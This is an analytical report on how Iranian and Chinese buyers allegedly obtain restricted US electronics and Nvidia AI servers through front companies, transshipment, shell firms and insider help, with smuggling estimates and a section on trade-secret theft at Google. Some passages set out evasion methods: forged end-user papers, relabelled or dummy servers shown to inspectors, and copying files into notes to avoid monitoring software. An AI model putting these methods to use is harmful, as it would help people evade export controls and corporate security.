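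The fronts bought from 15 American manufacturers and distributors. Their purchases included digital integrated circuits, transistors, voltage suppressors, digital compasses, toggle switches and dowel pins. The item most likely to worry an export official was a filament winder, a machine that wraps fibre around a form and can make casings for rocket motors. Most of the rest would look normal in an order from a Chinese electronics wholesaler. Such goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

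American sellers often ask foreign buyers to state in writing who will use the goods. In 2019 one of the four, Yiu Wa Yung, allegedly submitted a statement naming a technology company in Jiangsu province as the user of a shipment meant for Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Yiu Wa Yung*. American exporters must also file an electronic declaration with the government that gives the destination and the end user. A seller deceived by the buyer's statement will repeat the false name there, so the shipment's papers match when it leaves the country.

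The parts reached Iran through China or Hong Kong. Routing goods through a third country is known as transshipment. A similar indictment, against a buyer named Khoshghadam, gives more detail on this leg and on the payments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, front companies in China and Malaysia paid the American seller, which shipped the goods to a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) in Hong Kong. The papers for this shipment concealed that the goods were going to Iran. In Hong Kong, someone repacked the goods with new shipping records that gave Iran as the destination but hid where they had come from by naming a non-American company as the sender.

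The front company also needs money from Iran, and ordinary banks will not transfer it for a sanctioned customer. Iran uses what American officials call a clandestine banking network of foreign trading companies that pay bills for sanctioned people and firms. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned one such company, Domus Trading of Hong Kong. The U.S. Treasury accuses it of trying to process payments for weapons in *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs*. An American seller paid this way receives an ordinary-looking transfer from an Asian trading firm.

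### Where each link can fail

A chain like Liu's depends on several people not looking closely. The table lists who could notice a problem at each link and why they may not.

| Link | What could expose it | Why it may hold anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian end user | A shared director or owner who connects it to the front | The seller sees only the front's name and rarely searches foreign company registers |
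| Front company | No website, no trading history, staff who do not understand the product | Setting up a replacement is cheap |
| End-user statement | A call or visit to the company it names | That company may really exist, and US officials need Beijing's consent to inspect it |
| American seller | Orders that do not fit the customer's business | The parts are ordinary and the customer pays |
| Export declaration | A freight or trading company listed as the final user | The government relies on exporters to report honestly |
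| Transshipment | A forwarder or customs officer who notices the new labels | The shipment may break no law in the port it passes through |
| Payment | A bank that asks why an unrelated company is paying | No Iranian name appears on the transfer |

Cheng considers private companies the first line of defence, since sellers could have noticed that several of Liu's fronts had little or no presence online. It is fair to expect that of a firm selling filament winders, but a distributor that ships thousands of small orders a week is unlikely to investigate a buyer of toggle switches. She also proposes that the government check export declarations as they arrive, perhaps with AI, and reject any that name a shipping company as the final user. This would be cheap and would stop careless smugglers, but it would not have caught the 2019 statement, which named a plausible technology company.

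Sanctions lists work slowly against such a network. The Treasury put Abascience, one of Liu's fronts, on its list in 2017, ten years after the scheme allegedly began, and the deliveries allegedly continued for another three years. Yung was not on the list until October 2023. Cheng searched global trade databases for the fronts and found nothing. The databases do not cover all the relevant years, but she suspects that companies also vanish once someone identifies them and reappear under other names. More than 360 organisations in China and Hong Kong are now on the US list for dealings with Iran, including many that trade in oil. The number is evidence of both the effort American investigators have made and how easily the networks find new companies.

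### Networking equipment by the ton

A case from June 2026 involves a simpler and, if the charges are true, much busier supply chain. Jamshid Ghomi, a 63-year-old citizen of both the United States and Iran, owns Faraz Pardaz Rayaneh, a computer networking company in Tehran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* describes hundreds of purchases he allegedly made through his own eBay and PayPal accounts between 2011 and 2023 and had delivered to intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 he also allegedly negotiated directly with suppliers in Minnesota and Nebraska. Prosecutors say he smuggled more than 250 metric tons of networking equipment into Iran through freight forwarders in Dubai between 2014 and 2018 alone.

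Ghomi allegedly used basic methods of concealment. He told his partners in the Emirates to keep his name off shipping papers and to leave invoices out of shipments bound for Iran. At least twice, he had them hide American equipment inside larger consignments. In emails, he and his colleagues called Iran "Motherland".

His customers included hundreds of Iranian companies and government bodies. Prosecutors describe the nuclear and military share as relatively small but significant, so not all 250 tons should be counted as military supplies. They allege that he sold to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran from 2017 to 2023, and to the defence ministry and related companies from 2014 to 2022. Ghomi signed a 2017 contract that included the ministry's name in the buyer's title.

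The company had annual sales of more than $10 million, which would buy many second-hand switches and routers but little AI hardware. A server with eight H100 chips has typically cost around $300,000, so $10 million would have bought about 33 of them if the company had spent it all on servers. An AI programme also needs networking equipment to link its chips, but prosecutors have not alleged that any of Ghomi's equipment was used for this.

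Ghomi's chain seems to have failed because of how he moved money. Liu's fronts needed to get payments from Iran to American sellers, but Ghomi also wanted his profits in California. He allegedly moved his company's revenue out of a sanctioned Iranian bank and within days received matching sums in the United States from unrelated trading companies and exchange houses in Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and the British Virgin Islands. The transfers carried descriptions such as "For Consulting Fees". More than $15 million arrived this way between 2011 and 2024. He reported it as a foreign inheritance, never declared more than $20,684 of income in a year, and claimed a tax credit for low earners in seven different years while paying for a mansion that prosecutors now value at $35 million. The tax authority's criminal investigators are leading the case with the export control agency.

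A judge denied Ghomi bail the day after his arrest. The Los Angeles Times' *Newport Coast businessman denied bail in Iran sanctions violations case* (2026) reports that his lawyer argued he would not flee to Iran because of his family, his recent heart surgery and the war, while the prosecutor noted that he had spent most of the previous two and a half years in Iran. *California CEO accused of selling computer equipment to Iran* (Watts and Pereira, 2026) reports that he did not enter a plea at his first hearing. The single charge, conspiracy to violate the emergency powers act that authorizes the embargo, carries up to 20 years in prison.

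### Buyers who posed as American companies

On the prosecutors' account, both Liu and Ghomi had to explain why goods were leaving the United States. A network that the Treasury sanctioned on 29 May 2026 did not have to, at least when it placed its orders. Its alleged leader, Ali Majd Sepehr, runs a company in Iran called Sorena Hushmand Samaneh. The Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran’s Military* accuses him of impersonating small American businesses to buy from other small American businesses. He registered domains that resembled those of real companies, and a State Department statement in Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* (2026) adds that the network built fake websites to match.

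The sale looked domestic to the seller, and a domestic sale requires no export declaration or investigation of a foreign end user. An associate, Mohammadali Mansour Darehshiri, paid American freight forwarders to store the goods in their warehouses and ship them to the Emirates. Two front companies in Dubai, one of which he had founded, received the goods, and he arranged for them to be sent on to Iran.

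Sepehr's company obtained network security and encryption products in this way. He also tried to buy spectrum analysers, which measure radio signals, and non-linear junction detectors, which find hidden electronics such as listening devices. The intended recipient was a company under the defence ministry. In the earlier cases, the American sellers were paid, and the crime was sending the goods to Iran. In this case, dozens of American companies allegedly lost millions of dollars, which suggests that the network did not pay for everything it took. If so, it stole goods as well as transferring them illegally.

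Posing as an American buyer creates its own risks. The network needed American warehouses and an American domain registrar, and an associate in Italy paid for the domains from a US financial account. Investigators can obtain records from all of these businesses with a court order, which a freight forwarder in Hong Kong can ignore. The impersonated companies may also find out when a supplier bills them for something they never ordered. Still, the Treasury's sanctions only freeze assets within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with the people listed, most of whom live in Iran. The Treasury can impose these sanctions without proving its accusations in court.

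### A coordinating body with a new name

American officials believe that an Iranian state organisation coordinates at least some of this buying. It now calls itself the Center for Progress and Development of Iran (CDPI), but they have known it since 2012 as the Center for Innovation and Technology Cooperation (CITC). The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran*, published on 8 May 2026, says that the organisation "coordinates Iranian technology acquisition efforts".

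The evidence accompanying this claim is about weapons. The organisation sought shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles from China. A Shanghai trading company helped with the purchases, and a company in Dubai transferred millions of dollars to another in Hong Kong. Intermediaries in Hong Kong and Belarus hid that the customer was Iranian. The methods are much the same as in the Liu case, with the Emirates and Belarus added to the route. The Treasury has not cited a purchase of AI chips, though it is reasonable to suspect that an organisation with this role and these contacts would also buy computing hardware.

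### The Houses of Innovation and Technology

Iran also openly runs a network of trade offices abroad, the Iran Houses of Innovation and Technology. They belong to the Vice Presidency for Science, Technology and Knowledge-Based Economy, a government department that supports high-tech companies. The first Chinese branch opened in May 2015 in Suzhou, in a state-owned nanotechnology park that hosts institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A branch in Guangzhou followed in 2018, and by 2024 the network had 12 offices in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. In July 2025 the vice presidency told Iranian state media that its new office in Beijing was ready to help secure industrial goods and technologies.

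Much of these offices' work is normal trade promotion, such as providing desks and meeting rooms, researching markets, and helping Iranian companies sell abroad. Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions compliance, describes them mainly as a channel for exports, including drones and other dual-use products. It warns that the businesses around the network could also help Iran import goods.

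Gering, in *‘Knowledge-Based’ Economy Facilitates Tech Transfers to Iran*, makes the stronger claim that the network is a main channel for acquiring sanctioned dual-use technology from China. His evidence consists largely of the network's ties to sanctioned and military organizations. The body that supervises the Chinese branches descends from an office under US sanctions for military procurement, and its head teaches at the Revolutionary Guard's main academy. Thirteen of the 16 Iranian companies on the Beijing office's website are under sanctions. One brochure advertises help in supplying Iranian firms with materials and components.

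Gering's clearest example of the network's role in finding dual-use technology is a seminar that the Suzhou office hosted in March 2023. A Nanjing company showed the Iranian guests its motion platforms, machines that tilt and shake a simulator cabin. Small platforms are used in amusement rides, but better ones are used to train pilots and test missile guidance sensors, which is why many countries control their export. The company's founder once led a military drone research unit. Gering does not report that the company sold the guests any platforms.

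The links to AI are weaker still. In 2016, representatives of two Chinese AI companies, iFLYTEK and CloudWalk, attended a ceremony in Tehran where Iran's vice presidency and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an agreement creating a fund for joint research in several fields, including AI. Both companies are now on the Entity List, but their attendance is not evidence of a transfer.

Kharon found that the business manager of the Moscow office also runs a trading company in Tehran. In November 2024, the company advertised that it could supply electronic parts from different countries, and mentioned demand from the defence industry. Kharon also traced a German AI and data company to the manager of the Istanbul office. The Iranian firm that controls the German company has ties to CDPI, the purchasing organisation. This is the most direct known connection between the trade offices and CDPI.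 Kharon did not identify a particular restricted item that reached Iran in either case.

It is well established that the Iranian state controls these offices, that they promote many sanctioned companies, and that they introduce Iranian firms to Chinese suppliers with military customers. But there is no published evidence that an illegal shipment went through the Suzhou office. Its known trade is also tiny. By October 2021, after six years, the Chinese branches had concluded just over 15 export contracts, worth $2.5 million in total. Ghomi's company allegedly sold four times as much in a single year. Gering accepts that the volume is modest but expects it to grow as Iran rebuilds after the war. He may be right, since most of Iran's military industry now needs replacing.

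A sale the offices arrange might not be an illicit transfer. If a Chinese company sells Iran a Chinese machine with too little American content or technology to fall under US export controls, the company risks being put on the sanctions list but has not diverted anything from an American exporter.

### Chipmaking tools from SMIC

Iran can get restricted goods from a willing partner without deceiving anyone. The most serious allegation of this kind is against the Chinese foundry SMIC. In *China’s top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*, published by Reuters on 26 March 2026, a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran, Holland and Alper (2026) reported that SMIC had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military for about a year. They cited two senior Trump administration officials, one of whom said the support "almost certainly" included training in SMIC's technology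 and that there was no reason to believe it had stopped.

Both officials spoke anonymously and did not say which machines Iran had received, how many, or whether they were American. Re-exporting an American tool to Iran would probably violate the embargo. A Chinese tool could also need a US licence if it exceeded the 10% limit on American content, but nobody outside the government can judge that without knowing which model it is.

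SMIC did not respond to the reporters, but it has previously denied having ties to China's military industry. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was "not familiar with the situation", but added that certain recent media reports had all turned out to be false, according to AFP's *China blasts ‘false’ news after report says chipmaker SMIC supplying Iran*. On 9 April the defence ministry rejected the SMIC report as disinformation, according to Business Standard's *China denies reports of support to Iran's military during war with US* (2026).

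The SMIC allegation is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed. The officials who made it belonged to a government that was at war with Iran and had spent years trying to hold SMIC back, and they offered no documents. But Chinese denials of military support for Iran do not settle much either. In April the same ministry denied having sent air-defence systems. By the end of May, Gering notes, intelligence sources were telling American media that a Chinese-made shoulder-fired missile had shot down an American F-15 over Iran. The missile could have reached Iran before the war or through a middleman, so the denial and the report may both be true.

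Even if the official's account is entirely accurate, it does not mean that Iran can make AI chips. A modern chip passes through hundreds of processing steps on many kinds of machine, and SMIC itself struggles to make 7-nanometre chips even with all its resources. The official said that the tools could be used for any electronics that require chips. Military electronics mostly use much older and simpler chips, including transistors and voltage suppressors like those Liu's network was allegedly buying from American distributors. A modest factory for such parts would make Iran less dependent on smugglers. The training could be more valuable than the machines, since it would pass on practical knowledge that Iran otherwise has to get from its own universities or from engineers accused of taking secrets from American employers.

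### A satellite and sixteen A800s

CNBC has reported that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, trained an image model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought one of the company's satellites. These two facts do not establish that American chips were helping Iran to pick out targets from space.

A satellite and an image model are separate products. A customer who buys a satellite gets the spacecraft and the pictures it takes. The model is software, which the company may have kept for its own use or sold only to other customers. Evidence that Iran used the model could be a contract that included automated analysis, a copy of the model on an Iranian computer, or images delivered with the model's labels. Without such evidence, Iran's only known link to the chips is that it was a customer of the same company.

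It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule to get the chips, since most Chinese companies could buy the A800 without a licence until October 2023. Sixteen A800s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 80,000, roughly the same as five H100s. The case still points to a limit of hardware controls, because running a trained model usually takes much less computing power than training it. If Chang Guang ever shared this model, Iran could probably run it on a single good graphics card.

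### The comparison with Russia

Russia buys Western chips in similar ways, but its arms makers, unlike Iran's, could buy many Western components openly until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and designed their missiles and drones around them. Since then they have relied on traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates. Iranian orders also pass through several of these places. The United States and its allies have responded with a shared list of the goods that Russia's weapons makers need most, sorted by customs code, and Cheng recommends that companies take special care to keep the same goods from being diverted through China to Iran. Russia has a larger economy than Iran and a land border with China, which Iran lacks, so it can probably buy more through the same kinds of traders. Russia is also among the buyers of drones and other weapons that Iran has built with American technology,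 according to the State Department's reward notice.

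## How banned AI chips reach China

The smugglers who supply China use front companies and third countries much as Iran's buyers do, but they handle far more money. In the largest Chinese case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks, dozens of times what Jamshid Ghomi's company in Tehran allegedly sold in a year. The goods are also more conspicuous, because Chinese buyers want servers that typically hold eight Nvidia chips, cost as much as a house and carry serial numbers. Inspectors sometimes go looking for these servers, so a smuggler may have to fool them as well as the seller.

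### From the server maker to Shenzhen

Nvidia typically sells its chips to manufacturers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which build them into servers. Some servers go straight to the company that will use them. Others go to one of a few big distributors and then to one of many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

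US export law also applies to foreign resellers, but American investigators usually need another government's help to see the resellers' records. Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for a resale only if they know that the reseller intends to divert the goods. They must follow up suspicious signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the truth, but *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) argues that the law still gives them a reason to do minimal checking and know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips.

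A paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an order that journalists at The Information reconstructed from smugglers' accounts and procurement documents. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, for $120 million, and went to a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks, in case Nvidia sent someone to check, before they went to China.

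A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. Some traders send servers from Malaysia, Japan or Indonesia to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen, sometimes in boxes labelled as tea or toys. In the 2024 cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States. Such low prices suggest that many smugglers were competing for customers and few expected to be caught.

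### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with Super Micro, a California server maker. AP identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a company co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order. If the charges are true, senior people at the seller were running the false customer, whereas the American sellers in the Iranian cases had been deceived.

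Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. They went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian buyer, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The conspirators then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. The total could be several times higher, since that figure covers only those weeks.

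The buyer still had to account for the machines. When the US Commerce Department came to inspect them, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They used a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. The trick works on an inspector who only compares stickers with a list, but switching on a few machines would have exposed it.

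Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. His plea is not proof against Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, while Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

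Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company says the alleged conduct broke company policy and evaded its controls. Singapore is also investigating and complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation. Super Micro disputes this. Tom's Hardware names Alibaba as the alleged recipient of servers that passed through a Thai company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

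### Cases in Texas, California and Taiwan

Operation Gatekeeper, which American prosecutors announced in December 2025, produced what they describe as their first conviction for AI chip diversion. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell with almost no assets. Companies and individuals with ties to China wired more than $50 million, which Hsu used to buy H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. The shipping papers listed them as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. A judge was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026.

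Two other men, arrested in New York and Virginia, face related charges. Prosecutors accuse them of working with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Intermediaries bought the chips by pretending they were for American customers, or for customers in countries that needed no licence. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that the group then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

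On 1 October 2026 Greg Lui, owner of the Californian firm Earthmade Computer, appeared in court on charges of conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using paperwork that named permitted users. The alleged buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. No court has ruled on the charges.

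The case in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, began when coast guard investigators found a man surnamed Yu allegedly using false documents to export AI servers. The investigation led prosecutors to employees of Nvidia and Super Micro in Taiwan. They charged nine people in August 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. UDN's later report, *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, lists eight defendants.

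According to prosecutors, the Taiwanese company Feihu bought 130 B300 servers from Super Micro and said it would install them in a rented data centre. Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to check the site on 10 September 2025. Feihu's "lease" was a price quotation, and the space could not have supported 130 such servers. An Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang allegedly knew this, concealed it from Nvidia's inspectors and asked the company to speed up the deal before the review was complete. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that the money came from Chinese companies.

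Feihu received the servers in three deliveries. It sold the first two machines to customers in China after its original buyer failed to pay. The last 56 were about to be shipped onward through Japan when Taiwanese customs asked for an export permit. Yu forged the application, and the forgery exposed the scheme. At a hearing in November, the data centre's project manager denied any crime, compared his employer to a landlord and said customers often move their servers. If the prosecutors are right, site visits by two of the industry's biggest companies failed to stop the sale.

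### What Nvidia told the Senate

Nvidia argues that smuggled servers are a bad purchase. After the Super Micro indictment, it told AP that it provides no service or support for such systems and called enforcement "rigorous and effective". Lack of support must be costly when parts fail, but if Chinese buyers pay about as much for a smuggled chip as Americans pay for a lawful one, they are evidently willing to go without it.

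Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less confident when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him conceding that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the diversion happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

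In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia has never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. His wording fits the legal test, since Nvidia's liability for a resale depends on what it knew. He also mentions a new anti-smuggling technology called Fleet Intelligence and concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Huang testified that the chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation and that Megaspeed had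 blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that Huang said he had learned of the investigation "sometime in 2024", at least five months before Nvidia stopped the sales. During part of that time he was having an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He told the senators that he had given her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

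It is still unclear whether Megaspeed smuggled anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren said some of its chips had reportedly turned up in data centres in China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still looking. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

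### Estimates of the total

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled two smuggling pathways separately and split each into factors such as the number of vendors and the number of chips each vendor sells in a year. They chose a range of plausible values for each factor based on press reports, then weighted the two pathways by probability and combined them. For example, 100 vendors who each sold 1,400 chips would account for the median. The total would double if there were 200 vendors, or halve if each sold only 700 chips, which explains why the range is so wide.

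The evidence behind those values is their weak point. Much of it comes from brokers who spoke to journalists, and brokers may exaggerate to attract business. Two reports may also describe the same shipment. But the reports may miss some shipments too, because the most careful smugglers probably don't give interviews. In 2023, the two researchers had guessed there was an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, so the press reports raised their central estimate more than tenfold.

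As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, there would be 68,400 chips in servers and 30,000 on single cards, or roughly 100,000 in total. Some listings are surely fake, and several dealers may be advertising the same stock. The largest deals would not be listed, because buyers negotiate them privately. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

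Court cases offer a firmer but much narrower count. The table converts the dollar amounts into numbers of chips, assuming that an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000. The Malaysian broker's order, at $50,000 a chip, matches the upper figure. The Operation Gatekeeper figure excludes about $100 million worth of chips that prosecutors say they kept from leaving the country.

| Case | Amount that may have reached China | Chips at $400,000 a server | Chips at $300,000 a server |
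|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At most $60 million | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Super Micro, April to May 2025 | $510 million | 10,200 | 13,600 |
| Greg Lui | $300 million | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Keelung | 74 servers | 592 | 592 |
| Total | | about 18,000 | about 23,800 |

If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro orders went to China, that case alone would account for 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Estimates based on prosecutions leave out uncaught smugglers and include some defendants who may be acquitted. Using prices to estimate volume adds another error, because newer servers cost more but also do more work. If the CNAS median is roughly right, the prosecutions cover only a small part of the trade.

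Any estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 could also change considerably depending on where Megaspeed's chips are now. At the same prices, its $4.6 billion in imports would amount to between 92,000 and 123,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Most of the rest came from Huawei chips and legally exported Nvidia H20s. Grunewald and Fist expected the smuggled share to grow in 2025, when the US government restricted H20 sales, but the government has since approved sales of both the H20 and the more powerful H200.

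### From dollars to a training run

The lower estimate for the Super Micro shipments, about 10,000 chips, is enough to train a serious model. The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, times the number of seconds. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for the share, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

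10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused alarm in the United States in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The servers that allegedly left for China within three weeks could have done nearly eight times that much computation in about three months.

That is the best case for the smuggler, because it assumes that one buyer received all the servers, had fast networking to link them and could supply more than ten megawatts of power. If the servers were split among twenty customers, none of them could have done a training run of this size. R1 is also an old model now, and 10,000 H100s are less than 1% of the compute at Colossus 2. Still, a laboratory with an efficient method and 10,000 smuggled chips could have trained a model that was near the frontier at the start of 2025.

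### Renting instead of smuggling

Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could use banned chips without smuggling them. It could upload its data and code to a foreign data centre, train its model there and download the weights. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, where their owner was allowed to have them, and US officials did not count the service as an export. In their 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald still discuss control of cloud access as something that might come later.

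For most commercial work, renting chips was better than smuggling them. The customer could use the newest chips with the manufacturer's support, pay as it went and leave repairs to the operator, without needing a shell company or a warehouse of dummy hardware. But the operator or a change in US rules could cut off the customer's access, as Chinese laboratories are now finding out. A Chinese military institute would also be unwise to run secret work on a machine in another country.

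Chinese laboratories' reliance on rented chips is hard to measure, because the rentals needed no licence and left no official record. The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but gave no quantities. Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although only 300 AI companies had been founded in all of Southeast Asia since 2013, fewer than in Germany or Japan. They infer that a good share of the chips were bound for China.

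Lawful renting would produce the same import pattern. A data centre in Malaysia that serves a laboratory in Beijing imports far more chips than local companies need, but the chips can all stay in Malaysia. Singapore's share of revenue is also an imperfect guide, since a company can pay for chips there and install them elsewhere. The imports are better evidence of Chinese demand than of smuggling, and they suggest that Chinese use of rented chips was substantial.

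The new rule still leaves some room for smaller customers. A laboratory just under the threshold of about 750 H100s, running them at 40% of peak speed, would need about five months to match the computation used for R1.

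## Employees who take trade secrets

An employee can carry a company's trade secrets out on a phone, and months may pass before anyone notices because the company still has the originals. People who take such files usually had permission to read them, so investigators have to work out from messages, travel and copying habits whether an engineer was stealing, and for whom.

### Theft and espionage in US law

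Theft of trade secrets is one of two federal offences created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a secret, intended to profit from it or let anyone else besides its owner profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for each count.

Economic espionage carries a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. They do not have to show that anyone would profit or that the owner would be harmed.

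Espionage is hard to prove because it depends on whether the defendant had a foreign government in mind at the time of the theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors usually rely on messages, payments or a documented relationship. An engineer who mainly wants to get rich may leave none of these. The Chinese government promotes AI as national policy, so a prosecutor could argue that almost any successful Chinese start-up benefits the government. If courts accepted that argument, nearly every theft with a Chinese buyer would count as espionage.

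### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google in 2019, worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. Many of them run on Google's own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took files on these chips, on the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and on a network card Google designed to connect them.

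He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. The Wire China reports that he uploaded the first 129 files in May 2022 and more than 14,000 pages in all. The government claimed that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets. Pasting the text into notes removed the author names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software checked for. Google was recording six million uploads and downloads a day, so a few hundred unlabelled documents did not stand out.

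Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, in the month of the first uploads, and the company soon offered to make him its chief technology officer. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for linking thousands of AI chips. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

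Ding kept his Google job throughout. While he was in China looking for investors, an intern in California scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Prosecutors say Ding also set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president he had never met, and used it to recommend himself to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme for start-ups.

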